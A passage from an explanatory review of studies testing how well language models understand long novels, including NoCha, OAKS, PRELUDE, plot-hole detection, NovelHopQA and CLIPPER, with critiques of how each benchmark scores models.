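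The explanations also probably don't show how the models decided. The models were instructed to explain before answering, but Claude 3 Opus gave its verdict in the first sentence in 68% of cases and GPT-4-Turbo in 53%. GPT-4o did so in only 1%. In a trial with 176 claim pairs, GPT-4o's pair accuracy stayed between 48% and 50% whether it explained before answering, explained afterwards or gave no explanation. Claude 3 Opus's pair accuracy stayed at 40%.

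### Invented worlds and familiar ones

Genre made about as much difference as the scope of the evidence. The top six models together got 56.4% of pairs right for historical fiction, 46.8% for contemporary fiction and 38.8% for speculative fiction, which includes fantasy, science fiction and ghost stories. A novel set in present-day London relies on facts a model already knows, such as what a landlord is or how a funeral works, whereas a model reading *The Tainted Cup* has to learn from the book what an Apoth does.

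The score for historical fiction warrants some caution because it rests on only 67 pairs, and the researchers' definition of the genre includes realistic classics such as *Little Women*, which the models had almost certainly seen in training. The eight-point gap between contemporary and speculative fiction is more trustworthy, since it is based on hundreds of pairs and chance would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. Speculative novels are longer on average (148,000 tokens against 115,000), but length had little effect elsewhere in the data. Readers of speculative novels may also have written harder claims.

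If invented worlds are harder because a model can't rely on general knowledge, then some of its success with realistic novels comes from guessing what is plausible. For example, a guess that a grieving widow will behave like most grieving widows will often be right. NoCha's paired claims make such guessing less effective, because a good false claim is about as plausible as the true one, but they can't rule it out.

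Memory of the new books doesn't seem to have raised the scores much. Some of the 2023 books could have been in the training data, but most of the 2024 books probably were not. GPT-4o scored 56.7% on the 2023 books and 53.5% on the 2024 books, and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did worse on the 2024 books. The other four models did equally well or slightly better on the 2024 books. Leaving out the classics lowered GPT-4o's overall score by only half a point.

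### Where NoCha stands now

Karpinska and colleagues published the study at a conference in November 2024. According to a copy of a later version of the project page, *Genie Lamp A Novel Challenge for long-context language models*, the team added 164 pairs about 13 more books that month. On these pairs, it tested only models that had beaten chance on the original ones, and only the latest model of each family. For the new claims, the researchers placed more emphasis on reasoning over longer stretches of text and worked only with the readers who had written the best claims in the first round. The new pairs are therefore probably harder, so a later score may understate a model's progress since the first results.

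By February 2025, the best score had risen by almost 12 points in less than a year, to 67.4% of pairs judged correctly. *CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) reports this score for o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. If errors are independent, the model judged about 82% of single claims correctly. In the same study, training small open-weight models on claims written by another model raised their scores from between 16% and 24% to about 32%.

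Models have improved a great deal since o1-preview, and the leading 2026 models almost certainly score higher than 67.4%, though how much higher is hard to say.

*PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, August 2025), which tests whether models can tell if an invented backstory fits a novel, says that models had "largely conquered" the public part of NoCha. That part has 63 pairs of claims about four classics: *The Great Gatsby*, *Little Women*, *Anne of Green Gables* and *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*. NoCha's makers released only these pairs, partly because the new books are under copyright and partly to keep the other claims out of training data.

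Yu and colleagues' figures for the public part are less impressive than their description of them. On a scale where guessing scores 50 and people score 97, GPT-4o scored 80.2 without any text from the books and 73.8 with 20 passages from the relevant book. The scale counts each label separately, and by that measure GPT-4o had already scored 76.7% in 2024, mostly on new books. A score of 80.2 would correspond to labeling both claims correctly in about 64% of pairs. Stronger models had come out by August 2025 and may well have done much better, but the published table has no NoCha scores for them.

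More importantly, GPT-4o got its better score from memory. It could draw on more than a century of commentary about Jo March and Sherlock Holmes, and giving it the passages did not improve its score. The score is therefore almost no evidence of whether GPT-4o could follow an unfamiliar book. The public claims have also been online since 2024, so newer models may have trained on them.

The same problem affects most tests by outsiders, because anyone without access to NoCha's private claims has to rely on the four classics unless NoCha's team runs the test for them. In December 2025, *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding* still used NoCha with the original instructions.

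Even the private claims are becoming less useful, because the newest models may already know the plots of the books from 2023 and 2024. To rule this out, researchers would need claims about newer novels. At 2024 prices, 400 new pairs of claims labeled by scope would cost a little over $2,000. If half the pairs concerned local facts and half concerned the whole book, researchers could measure the gap in a single model's accuracy between the two kinds to within about ten points.

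## Can models track a story's state and judge what fits it?

NoCha's claims are about a finished book, but many facts in a novel change as the story goes on. For example, Pell takes the ferry to work until chapter 4 and walks over the bridge afterwards. A reader updates such facts and can then judge whether something new fits them, for instance whether a later scene contradicts an earlier one. Researchers who tested models on these abilities in 2025 and 2026 mostly reported poor results, though some of those results depend heavily on how the tests work.

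### A test without correct answers

Hamilton and colleagues used their forty little-read novels to test seven models. Ten of the novels are shorter than 32,000 tokens, ten have 32,000 to 64,000, ten have 64,000 to 128,000, and ten are longer. The models had three tasks:

1. Summarize the story in one sentence per chapter.
2. Give the last known location of every character.
3. Estimate how much time passes in the story.

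Having people annotate forty whole novels would have cost too much, so the researchers compared each model with itself instead of with correct answers written by people. The model first did each task on every chapter separately, and the researchers combined the results by joining the summaries, keeping the last location recorded for each character and adding up the time. Then the model did the task on the whole novel. Its score, from 0 to 1, is the similarity between the two answers.

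The score therefore measures how stable a model's answers are as the text gets longer, not whether they are correct. A model loses no points if it misreads a chapter the same way with and without the rest of the book, and it can lose points for understanding the book. A reader who has only chapter 4 would write that Pell takes up walking for the sake of his knees, while one who knows the whole novel might write that he starts avoiding the ferry. The second summary is better, but it would lower the score because it is less similar to the first.

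The paper's example from Anthony Trollope's *Christmas at Thompson Hall* is a small case of this. In the story, Mrs. Brown puts a mustard plaster on a sleeping stranger she mistakes for her husband. When given the whole story, GPT-4.1 named the stranger as Mr. Jones in its sentence about chapter 2, but its chapter-by-chapter version did not name him until chapter 5.

Adding up the time has a similar flaw. If a year passes between chapters 29 and 30, the sum may leave it out, and a model that correctly counts the year will then score lower.

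### Do models lose track after 64,000 tokens?

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that none of the seven models keeps a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens, and they repeated that conclusion when they published the study in March 2026. The table shows the scores for four of the models, and its last column gives the score for randomly paired answers.

| Model and task | Under 32,000 tokens | 32,000 to 64,000 | 64,000 to 128,000 | Over 128,000 | Random pairs |
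|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, summaries | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4.1, locations | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1, time | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Llama 4 Scout, summaries | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Llama 4 Scout, locations | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Llama 4 Scout, time | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V3, summaries | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
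| DeepSeek V3, locations | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3, time | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 3 27b, summaries | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.16 | too long | 0.25 |
| Gemma 3 27b, locations | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.01 | too long | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 27b, time | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.50 | too long | 0.22 |

For summaries, the conclusion is wrong about the best models. GPT-4.1 scored about 0.8 at every length, and the scores of Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed either. The scores of Gemma 3 and DeepSeek V3 fell sharply on the longest novels they could process. But Gemma's 0.16 is worse than the score for random pairs, which suggests that it often failed to produce a usable answer rather than gradually losing track of the plot.

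The conclusion depends mainly on the location results, where all seven models scored lower on novels of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens than on those of 32,000 to 64,000. But no model scored above 0.27 on locations at any length, and GPT-4.1 scored only 0.17 on the shortest books, so the scores had little room to fall.

Part of the reason is probably the scoring, which depends on how well the two lists of characters overlap. The usual measure of overlap, called Jaccard similarity, is

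overlap = names on both lists / names on either list

Suppose the chapter-by-chapter list for the ferry novel has ten people, including a clerk and a drowned passenger, and the whole-book list has only Marta, Pell, Ivo and the nephew. The overlap is 4/10, or 0.4, before locations are compared. The instructions asked for a brief answer, which encourages a model to leave out minor characters, and longer novels have more of them.

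The time estimates got worse on the longest books for GPT-4.1, but not for Llama 4 Scout or Gemini 2.0 Flash. These scores are the hardest to trust, because the averages in a chart in the 2025 version of the paper are roughly 0.8 to 0.9, far above any value in the paper's table.

### Shuffled and shortened novels

Hamilton and colleagues also varied the text and whether the task covered the first quarter, half, three quarters or all of the chapters. Shuffling the chapters lowered the scores for summaries and locations when the task covered a smaller part of the book, but had no consistent effect on the time estimates. The researchers infer that some models depend heavily on reading a story in order, although people would surely also struggle with a shuffled novel. GPT-4.1 still told the story of *Christmas at Thompson Hall* in the right order when its five chapters were shuffled, probably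 helped by the chapter headings.

Cutting the text after the relevant chapters raised the scores. The gain was largest when the task covered a small part of a long book, which is also when the cut removed the most text. This fits the NoCha results for short stories, where extra text also lowered some models' scores. But the cut also made the task easier in other ways, because a model given the whole novel had to stop its summary at the right chapter and write about the early chapters without using later events.

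All seven models came out between February and April 2025. The published abstract still reports seven models, so the 64,000-token limit applies to models about a year old when the study appeared in print. The researchers ran Qwen 3 with its reasoning turned off.

### Following one fact through a book

In very short stories, models are already better than people at tracking where objects are. For *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) wrote a program that generates readable stories in which people carry objects from place to place. A reader then has to say where one of the objects ended up.

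The 48 human participants had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. When they had to recall the location themselves, they got 87% right with one object in one place and 65% with three objects in three places. Their accuracy fell as the number of things to keep in mind grew, but it did not depend on how recently the story had mentioned the object. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, two models with about 70 billion parameters, made almost no mistakes, even with four objects in four places. They stayed accurate when the objects were replaced with made-up words or absurd things, so they were not just guessing where such an object would normally be.

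People would have done better with more time, and tracking a few objects in a few places is much simpler than tracking the cast of a novel. Still, these results suggest that the score of 0.17 probably understates how well GPT-4.1, a newer model, can track where characters are in a short novel.

*Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured something similar in 39 full-length novels, with human-checked answers. Its test, OAKS, gives the model a novel in chunks of about 2,000 tokens. After each chunk, the model answers the same multiple-choice questions about the story so far. A question about the ferry novel might be "How does Pell get to work?", whose answer changes in chapter 4. Answers in OAKS change more often, an average of 4.7 times per question.

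Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the questions, and freelancers who knew the books corrected them and worked out the right answer at every point. This cost $17,400. The 870 questions that were kept have five or six options on average, so random guessing would get a little under 20% right.

| Model | All questions | Answers that seldom change | Answers that often change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.7% | 83.7% | 72.9% |
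| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.5% | 80.3% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.6% | 75.2% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.7% | 73.4% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 51.3% | 59.1% | 47.9% |

Both Gemini Pro models were right about three quarters of the time in novels that average 150,000 tokens, so they clearly keep track of a story's state to a large extent. A single missed change can cause repeated errors, because the model stays wrong at every chunk until it corrects its answer or the right answer changes again. Some models tended to miss changes, while others changed a correct answer for no good reason. Accuracy was lower later in the books and on questions that required several chunks.

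Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, did no better than its predecessor. This is weak evidence that progress on this ability had stalled, because the difference was only one point and the test may slightly favor the model that drafted its questions. Kim, Lee and colleagues also give no human score, and a person who had to answer every question about 78 times over a novel would sometimes make mistakes too.

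The questions are also fairly local. When Gemini 2.5 Pro received only the 30 most relevant chunks, it scored 75.8%, almost the same as with all the text so far. A model can find how Pell gets to work in the latest passage that mentions it, without working out why he changed his route.

### Judging an invented past

PRELUDE, a test by Yu and colleagues, has 795 short prequels about 40 characters from 13 books, including *Rebecca*, *The Count of Monte Cristo* and *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*. Each prequel describes something that supposedly happened to a character before the book begins, and the model has to decide whether it is consistent with the book.

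A prequel to the ferry novel might read, "As a young man, Pell lost a brother in a shipwreck, and ever since he has warned people about unsafe boats." No sentence in the novel contradicts this. Only a reader who has worked out that Pell knew about the ferry and kept quiet would reject it.

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o wrote the prequels. Four people labeled the prequels, each working on books they had read several times. Each prequel took about ten minutes to label.

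| Label | What it means | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent, core | The prequel fills in something the book leaves open | 270 |
| Consistent, irrelevant | It is a side story that conflicts with nothing | 164 |
| Contradictory, global | It makes the plot or a character's motives unreasonable, or clashes with the style of the book | 267 |
| Contradictory, local | A single detail in the book contradicts it | 94 |

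Yu and colleagues report that 88% of the cases require evidence from several parts of the book. This seems to be the share of cases that are not local contradictions (701 of 795), so it includes all 434 consistent prequels. A careful reader would have to consider the whole book to make sure that nothing in it conflicts with a prequel, but a model can accept a prequel just because it sounds plausible. The clearest tests of global comprehension are the 267 global contradictions, a third of the total, and some of those are about tone, such as a general who learns magic in a largely realistic historical novel.

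The labelers agreed fairly well with each other, but some labels are open to argument. In *The Count of Monte Cristo*, the hero learns much of what he knows from a fellow prisoner, the priest Faria. The labelers labeled a prequel in which Faria studies an Indian medical text in Goa a contradiction, mainly because he never shows expertise in medicine or poisons. They labeled another, in which he enters the University of Bologna at 12, consistent because he is a learned man.

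### Models that had not read the book

PRELUDE's main score averages F1 on the consistent prequels and F1 on the contradictory ones. Guessing gives about 50. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 65.1 on the full set, and people scored 81.7 on a sample of 100 cases. The table compares results on that sample. In the last column, an answer counts only if it is right and its stated reasons are valid.

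| What they had to work with | Who answered | Average F1 | Right answers | Right answers with valid reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No text from the book | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.3 | 69% | 43% |
| No text from the book | DeepSeek-R1 | 65.0 | 65% | 47% |
| 40 passages from the book | DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1 | 66% | 47% |
| 40 passages from the book | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.7 | 66% | 47% |
| The web | OpenAI's Deep Research | 62.5 | 63% | 51% |
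| The book | People | 81.7 | 82% | 79% |

No model received a whole book. In the plain setting, models were given the instructions, five worked examples and the prequel, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 65.1 comes entirely from its recall of the novels. In the retrieval setting, they also got 40 passages of 500 tokens each. Those 20,000 tokens are roughly 5% of a book, since the books that Yu and colleagues sampled to compare PRELUDE with other tests average about 408,000 tokens. The human participants judged books they knew well and searched for evidence as they went. The gap of about 16 points therefore compares people who had read the books with models that were shown at most a small part of them.

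In PRELUDE, a model can remember the plot of *Rebecca* and reason from that, as a person might years after reading it. Yu and colleagues argue that memory is of little use because the prequels are new, but that only means the model can't have memorized the answers.

The gap between models and people looks even larger in reasoning. Yu and colleagues put it at more than 30 points, although Deep Research, at 51%, was only 28 points behind people. Guessing on yes-or-no questions would account for much of this gap. A model that knows 37 of 100 answers and guesses the other 63 will get about 68 right, including about 31 by luck. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 69% right and gave valid reasons for 43%, which is, if anything, slightly better than the 37% in this example. The models' low reasoning scores are therefore largely another sign that they often didn't know the answer, which is unsurprising because they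 didn't have the book.

On the full set, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 65.1 to 60.7 when it was given passages from the book. On their project page, Yu and colleagues treat such drops as evidence that better general reasoning doesn't necessarily improve reasoning over long texts. But they also noticed that models given passages rejected too many prequels, often over minor or debatable inconsistencies. GPT-4o did much the same in NoCha when it had only five excerpts. A model that sees only 5% of a book lacks much of the information it would need to confirm that something fits. The passages did raise the scores of most other models, including GPT-4o, which rose from 57.8 to 62.9.

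PRELUDE shows that remembering a famous novel, even with some passages at hand, is not enough for a model to judge reliably what fits it, but it doesn't test how well a model judges after reading the whole book. Gemini 2.5 Pro's context window could have held a book of average length, and other researchers do test models with whole books. In *MEMENTO* (2026), for example, GLM-5.3 answered 74.3% of questions about books correctly with the entire book in its context window. Nobody seems to have published PRELUDE scores for models given the full text.

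### Finding plot holes

A reader with a good grasp of a story should also notice when it contradicts itself. In the Sherlock Holmes stories, Dr. Watson's old war wound is in his shoulder in one place and in his leg in another. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, call this a continuity error. If F is the set of everything that is true in a story, a statement e in F is a continuity error when

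F without e implies that e is false

In practice, a reader also needs common sense to see the contradiction, because stories leave a lot unsaid.

Ahuja and colleagues made stories with such errors from old fairy tales, myths and other short fiction:

1. A model divides a story into three acts.
2. It lists facts from the first act and keeps those that matter moderately to the plot. Changing a trivial fact would make no difference, and changing a central one would turn the story into nonsense.
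3. A model rewrites the whole story as if one of these facts were false.
4. The researchers join the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
5. A model that knows which lines have changed checks whether they really contradict the first act.
6. At least three people check the result, and the story stays in if most of them agree that the error is real.

About 70% of the stories that reached the last step passed. The main set has 207 stories with an inserted error and 207 unedited ones, and its stories average 731 words. A second set has 200 fairy tales, 97 of them with an error. The tales average 2,703 words, slightly less than an average chapter in the novels Hamilton and colleagues used.

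The models had to decide whether each story contained an error. In a stricter version, they also had to point to a sentence with the error and a sentence it contradicts. Always answering "no error" earns about half the points in both versions.

| Who answered | Short stories, yes or no | Short stories, strict | Longer stories, yes or no | Longer stories, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 67% | 56% | 35% |
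| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 73% | 66% | 54% | 37% |
| o1, medium effort | 70% | 65% | 61% | 53% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 64% | 58% | 56% | 42% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 63% | 47% | 45% | 7% |
| Always "no error" | 50% | 50% | 51% | 51% |
| People | 76% | 68% | not tested | not tested |

On the short stories, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did as well as the nine students of English who provided the human score. Finding plot holes is evidently hard for people too. The students tended to overlook errors but seldom reported one where there was none. Models raised false alarms more often. They mistook a character's bluff for a contradiction, lost track of who was still alive, or treated magic in a fairy tale as an error.

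On the longer stories, almost every model scored close to random guessing. With 200 stories, the scores have a margin of error of about seven points, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 20-point drop is far too large to be chance. A likely reason is that the number of sentence pairs that could conflict grows with the square of a story's length, so a story 3.7 times as long has about 14 times as many pairs.

Length may not be the only cause. The longer set consists entirely of fairy tales, which the models tended to misjudge anyway, while the short set is more varied. There is also no human score for the longer stories, so it's unclear how much worse people would have done on them. Some of the unedited stories may also have real plot holes, so the 14% of short ones that the best checker flagged may not all be false alarms.

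These models did badly on texts the length of a single chapter, so the length of a novel can't explain their poor performance. In this task, unlike in OAKS or the stories about moving objects, the model isn't told what to look for. A model that can answer "Did Pell know that the ferry was unsafe?" might never consider that question without being asked.

The scores in the table are for models from early 2025 or before, and scores for newer models are hard to find. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (December 2025) tested a training method on the short stories, but for comparison it quoted the old results of 53% for Qwen2.5-32B and 63% for o3-mini. Later models may well find far more of the errors, since they are so much better at other kinds of reasoning, but no published result shows how many more.

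## Why do models fail on long stories, and what helps?

Models missed plot holes even in fairy tales no longer than a chapter, so length is only part of the problem. A model that reads the whole ferry novel and misses Pell's guilt could have gone wrong in several ways:

- It didn't find all the evidence, such as his talk with the nephew in chapter 22.
- It found everything, but it reasons worse in a long text than in a short one.
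- It had the four details in view and didn't see that they point to one explanation.
- It had too little practice with such tasks in training.

The remedy depends on why the model fails. A program that picks out the right passages would help a model that overlooks evidence or reasons badly in long texts, but it wouldn't help a model that can't connect the passages. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 help separate these causes.

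### Finding the evidence

*Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and others, is the best-known study of where models overlook information. It found that models used information best when it was at the beginning or end of the input. Gupta and colleagues cite it as showing drops of more than 20 points when the information was in the middle. If this pattern held for novels, a model would tend to miss chapters 15 and 22 of the ferry novel and do better with chapters 4 and 36.

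The evidence from novels doesn't fit that pattern well. In HAMLET, models recalled the most details from the last fifth of a book, but about as few from the beginning as from the middle. *Storyline Trees* (Ou and Lapata, 2026) cites two 2025 papers that complicate the original result. One reports that position biases shift as an input approaches the limit of the context window, and the other that the distance between relevant pieces of information matters too. Distance would be a problem for the question about Pell, since 32 chapters separate the first clue from the last. Position probably still matters, but "the middle gets lost" is too simple a rule. No published study seems to have mapped these effects in novels for the leading models of 2026.

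Models have become better at finding a single fact. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) notes that earlier long-context models failed even fairly simple needle tests, which the best models now pass almost perfectly. Finding several things at once is harder. In figures the programmer Simon Willison posted in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 77.0% on a test with eight items hidden in 128,000 tokens, compared with 58.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 47.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

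Search was also a large part of the difficulty in SagaScale, where letting models search repeatedly led to correct answers on most of the questions that all of them had missed when given three passages. But SagaScale's questions make clear what to search for, unlike the question about Pell.

### Does length itself do harm?

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to make the relevant information so easy to find that failure to find it could not explain a wrong answer. They used short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, plus a simple task of their own in which the model gets the values of 50 variables and has to add up three of them. They put the information first and the question last, with essays by Paul Graham as filler in between. In a separate trial, the model had to recite the information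 and the question exactly.

With an input of 30,000 tokens, about a quarter of the length of a typical new novel, the small open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems without a mistake, but its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2%.

One possible reason is that the filler takes up attention. The weights that a model's attention mechanism gives to the tokens must add up to one, so more weight for some tokens means less for others. Nikolay Savinov of Google DeepMind made this point in an interview that The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on. In a simplified case, a relevant token has a score of s, and n other tokens each have a score of zero. Then

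weight of the relevant token = eˢ / (eˢ + n)

If the relevant token's attention score is 10 higher than every other token's, it gets a weight of 0.96 among 1,000 other tokens, 0.42 among 30,000 and 0.15 among 128,000. A model can learn to give relevant tokens higher scores, so this dilution isn't a fixed limit, but it shows how even meaningless filler could hurt performance.

Du, Tian and colleagues therefore replaced the essays with blank spaces. The two small models they tested, Llama and Mistral 7B, did better than with essays but still lost accuracy. In one example with 25,000 spaces, a model correctly writes that x2 equals 100, then a few lines later writes that it can't solve the problem because it doesn't have the value of x2.

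In a stricter version, the researchers blocked all of the small models' attention to the filler, so the models worked from the same words as in the short problem, only with a larger distance between the information and the question. The table shows their accuracy without filler and with 30,000 tokens of it. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 received blank spaces instead, because blocking attention requires access to a model's inner workings.

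| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, blocked filler | Mistral 7B, blocked filler | GPT-4o, spaces | Gemini 2.0, spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three variables | 97% → 47% | 66% → 32% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| School mathematics | 86% → 67% | 65% → 49% | 88% → 81% | 83% → 89% |
| General knowledge | 63% → 42% | 54% → 42% | 82% → 81% | 82% → 78% |
| Programming | 57% → 7% | 35% → 27% | 68% → 65% | 86% → 84% |

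The small models got much worse even though nothing could distract them, so diluted attention isn't the whole explanation. Distance isn't the whole explanation either, because accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral when Du, Tian and colleagues put the blank spaces first and the information directly before the question. They connect the drops to earlier work that points to training as the cause, since models see some positions in a text far more often than others during training.

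Their summary mentions five models and reports accuracy losses of 13.9% to 85%, but losses of that size occurred in the small ones. In the tests with spaces, GPT-4o never lost more than 8.5 points and Gemini 2.0 never more than 11, and Gemini got better at mathematics. The researchers didn't measure how well the proprietary models recited, because these models sometimes refused. The results for a fifth model, Claude, are hard to use because two of its four rows are identical to the last digit, and the text and the table name different versions.

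Length alone can harm a model's reasoning, but it harmed the stronger models far less. Models differed similarly on NoCha's story collections.

The researchers also tested a simple remedy in which the model first recites the relevant information and then solves the problem using only that recitation. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the prompt, this raised Mistral's math score from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained at most four points on questions about collections of documents. The method works only if the model knows what to recite, and a model that thinks Pell walks because of his knees will leave his walks out.

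### One story at several lengths

Fiction.liveBench, from the writing site Fiction.live, applies a similar idea to stories. According to the research group Epoch AI, the test has 36 questions about 30 stories, and answering them requires following the order of events, understanding what characters think and drawing conclusions from hints. Each story has several shortened versions that keep the key details, so a model answers the same question at lengths ranging from a very short text to the full story.

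By 2025, the best models did almost as well on long versions as on short ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 achieves near-perfect performance on long context benchmark* reports that o3 scored 100% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6% at 128,000 tokens. A later article on the site reports that o3's score dropped sharply at 192,000 tokens, while a June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed above 90%. That length nearly fills o3's 200,000-token window, which must also hold its reasoning, so o3 may have run out of space rather than lost track of the story.

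With 36 questions, each answer counts for almost three percentage points, so the gap between 90.6% and 100% is only three or four answers. In the later results, o3 had a perfect score at 8,000 tokens and dipped at 16,000 and 60,000, probably by chance.

Whoever shortened a story also had to decide which details were key, and a model that gets the short version benefits from that decision. If someone cut the ferry novel to ten pages but kept the walks, the accounts, the nephew and the headstone, a reader would soon suspect Pell. A model that fails only on the full story may therefore have trouble telling which details matter, rather than with length itself. The high scores at 128,000 tokens are more impressive for this reason, and are good evidence that some models could follow a long story by the middle of 2025.

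### Does each extra step make a question harder?

NovelHopQA, the test by Gupta and colleagues, varies the length of the text and the number of passages a question needs. Its 4,000 questions come from 83 novels in the public domain. They are built like this:

1. A model names characters, places or objects that are central to the novel and occur at least 50 times.
2. GPT-4o writes a question about one paragraph that mentions one of them.
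3. A program adds another paragraph that shares this keyword and a second, related one. GPT-4o rewrites the question so that it depends on both paragraphs.
4. For harder questions, the program adds a third and a fourth paragraph in the same way.
5. The model under test gets a continuous stretch of the novel that contains all these paragraphs.

A two-step question about the ferry novel might be "What does the man who gave Marta a brass key pay for after the funerals?" A model has to identify Pell from the key, then find the passage that mentions the headstone. The table gives the average accuracy of seven models, including o1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

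| What the models received | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the source paragraphs | 94.2% | 93.8% | 93.5% | 93.2% |
| 64,000 tokens | 86.4% | 79.5% | 77.1% | 73.8% |
| 96,000 tokens | 83.5% | 76.5% | 74.7% | 71.9% |
| 128,000 tokens | 81.7% | 73.5% | 72.0% | 68.9% |

When working from a long text, the models scored about 13 points lower on tasks that took four reasoning steps than on tasks that took one. Gupta and colleagues conclude that reasoning in several steps remains a core challenge. But when the models received only the source paragraphs, the gap was one point. They could connect four paragraphs about as well as they could read one, as long as someone else had selected the paragraphs.

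The losses in long texts are no larger than one would expect if the models simply had to find more paragraphs. At 64,000 tokens, they answered 86.4% of one-step questions. If they had the same chance of finding each paragraph of a four-step question, and these chances were independent, they would find all four in

0.864 × 0.864 × 0.864 × 0.864 = 0.56

or 56% of cases. They actually got 74% right. The paragraphs share keywords, so finding one probably helps with the next, and some questions may not really need all four. In any case, the results give no reason to assume a separate difficulty with combining evidence.

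However, the test could hardly have revealed difficulty in combining evidence. Its scores for long texts exclude every question that any of the seven models missed when given only the source paragraphs. Gupta and colleagues discarded these questions to make sure the rest had answers, but this also removed those on which a model had the evidence and failed to combine it.

GPT-4o also had only the selected paragraphs when it wrote the questions. If a question was about what Marta carries into the office, and she carries in something else in a later chapter, a model given the longer text could give a true answer and get no credit. Ten students checked a sample of the questions, but only against the source paragraphs, not the rest of the novel. Some of the drop in scores on long texts may therefore be due to ambiguous questions.

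### Training on claims about books

Perhaps models do badly on whole novels because they have had little practice. Good exercises are expensive, so Pham and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to make them. Their method, CLIPPER, shortens a book before a model writes claims about it:

1. Claude outlines each chapter, listing the characters and five to seven major events. The outlines of a whole book come to about a tenth of its length. GPT-4o adds a summary of a few paragraphs.
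2. From the outlines, Claude writes pairs of claims, one true and one false, and explains which chapters support the answer. Half of the training claims combine events from at least two chapters, and the other half concern a single chapter.
3. Claude removes duplicates, which make up 59% of the claims. GPT-4o checks the rest against the outlines.
4. A small open-weight model then trains on the full text of each book together with the claims, explanations and answers.

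When Claude wrote claims directly from whole books, only 27% of a sample were free of errors, compared with 83% of those it wrote from outlines. Each claim written from an outline cost about five cents, while NoCha's human readers were paid about $1.70 per claim.

Pham and colleagues trained their models on 16,000 claims and tested them on other books. The table shows pair accuracy, where guessing would score 25%.

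| Model | CLIPPER's own test, before | After | NoCha, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 76.0% | 16.5% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.0% | 73.9% | 24.1% | 32.4% |

Llama gained 48 points on CLIPPER's test and 16 on NoCha. Even the smaller gain overstates the improvement, because training may mainly have stopped Llama from giving both claims in a pair the same answer. If errors are independent, its pair accuracy after training, 76.0% on CLIPPER's test and 32.2% on NoCha, corresponds to judging about 87% and 57% of single claims correctly.

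Pham and colleagues explain the difference convincingly. CLIPPER's test takes its claims from outlines, which contain major events, while NoCha's readers often relied on details that an outline would leave out. Pell's walks are such a detail, so CLIPPER's method would never produce the claim about him. Many of CLIPPER's claims about several chapters also just join two plain events, such as a character meeting two former convicts after a failed attempt on someone's life, and a model can check each event separately.

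Two further results suggest that the training taught little about connecting distant events. A model trained on claims about very short stories, averaging 742 tokens, reached 63.0% on CLIPPER's test. The same model reached 75.0% when trained on books, so most of the improvement required no long texts. Training only on single-chapter claims also worked better than training only on multi-chapter claims, even on test claims about several chapters. Pham and colleagues suspect that small models can't yet learn from the harder multi-chapter claims, but they didn't have the computing power to try larger models.

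Evidence from outside CLIPPER is mixed. *LongBench Pro* (2026) compared 46 models on a bilingual test that isn't limited to stories, and reports that training for long texts contributed more to comprehension than model size did. But when Ou and Lapata tested QwenLong-L1.5, a model with special training for long texts, on three sets of questions about novels, it did only slightly better than a standard model of the same size on two and worse on the third. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training.

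### Giving the model a map of the story

Ou and Lapata change how the model gets at the text rather than the model itself. They have a model divide each chapter into scenes and write a title, a short synopsis and a note on significance for each. From these descriptions, the model works out a few broad storylines and splits them into increasingly specific ones, down to four levels, to form a storyline tree. For the ferry novel, a broad storyline might be the company's decline, with Marta's quarrel with Ivo and the state of the boats beneath it.

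The model first gets the tree and the 20 scenes that best match the question. It then either answers or picks a storyline. If it picks a storyline, a program adds up to 20 more scenes that match the storyline's title. This can repeat for up to ten rounds. The table shows the results with the larger of two Qwen3 models. Tree of Agents is a rival method in which several copies of a model each read part of the book and exchange what they find.

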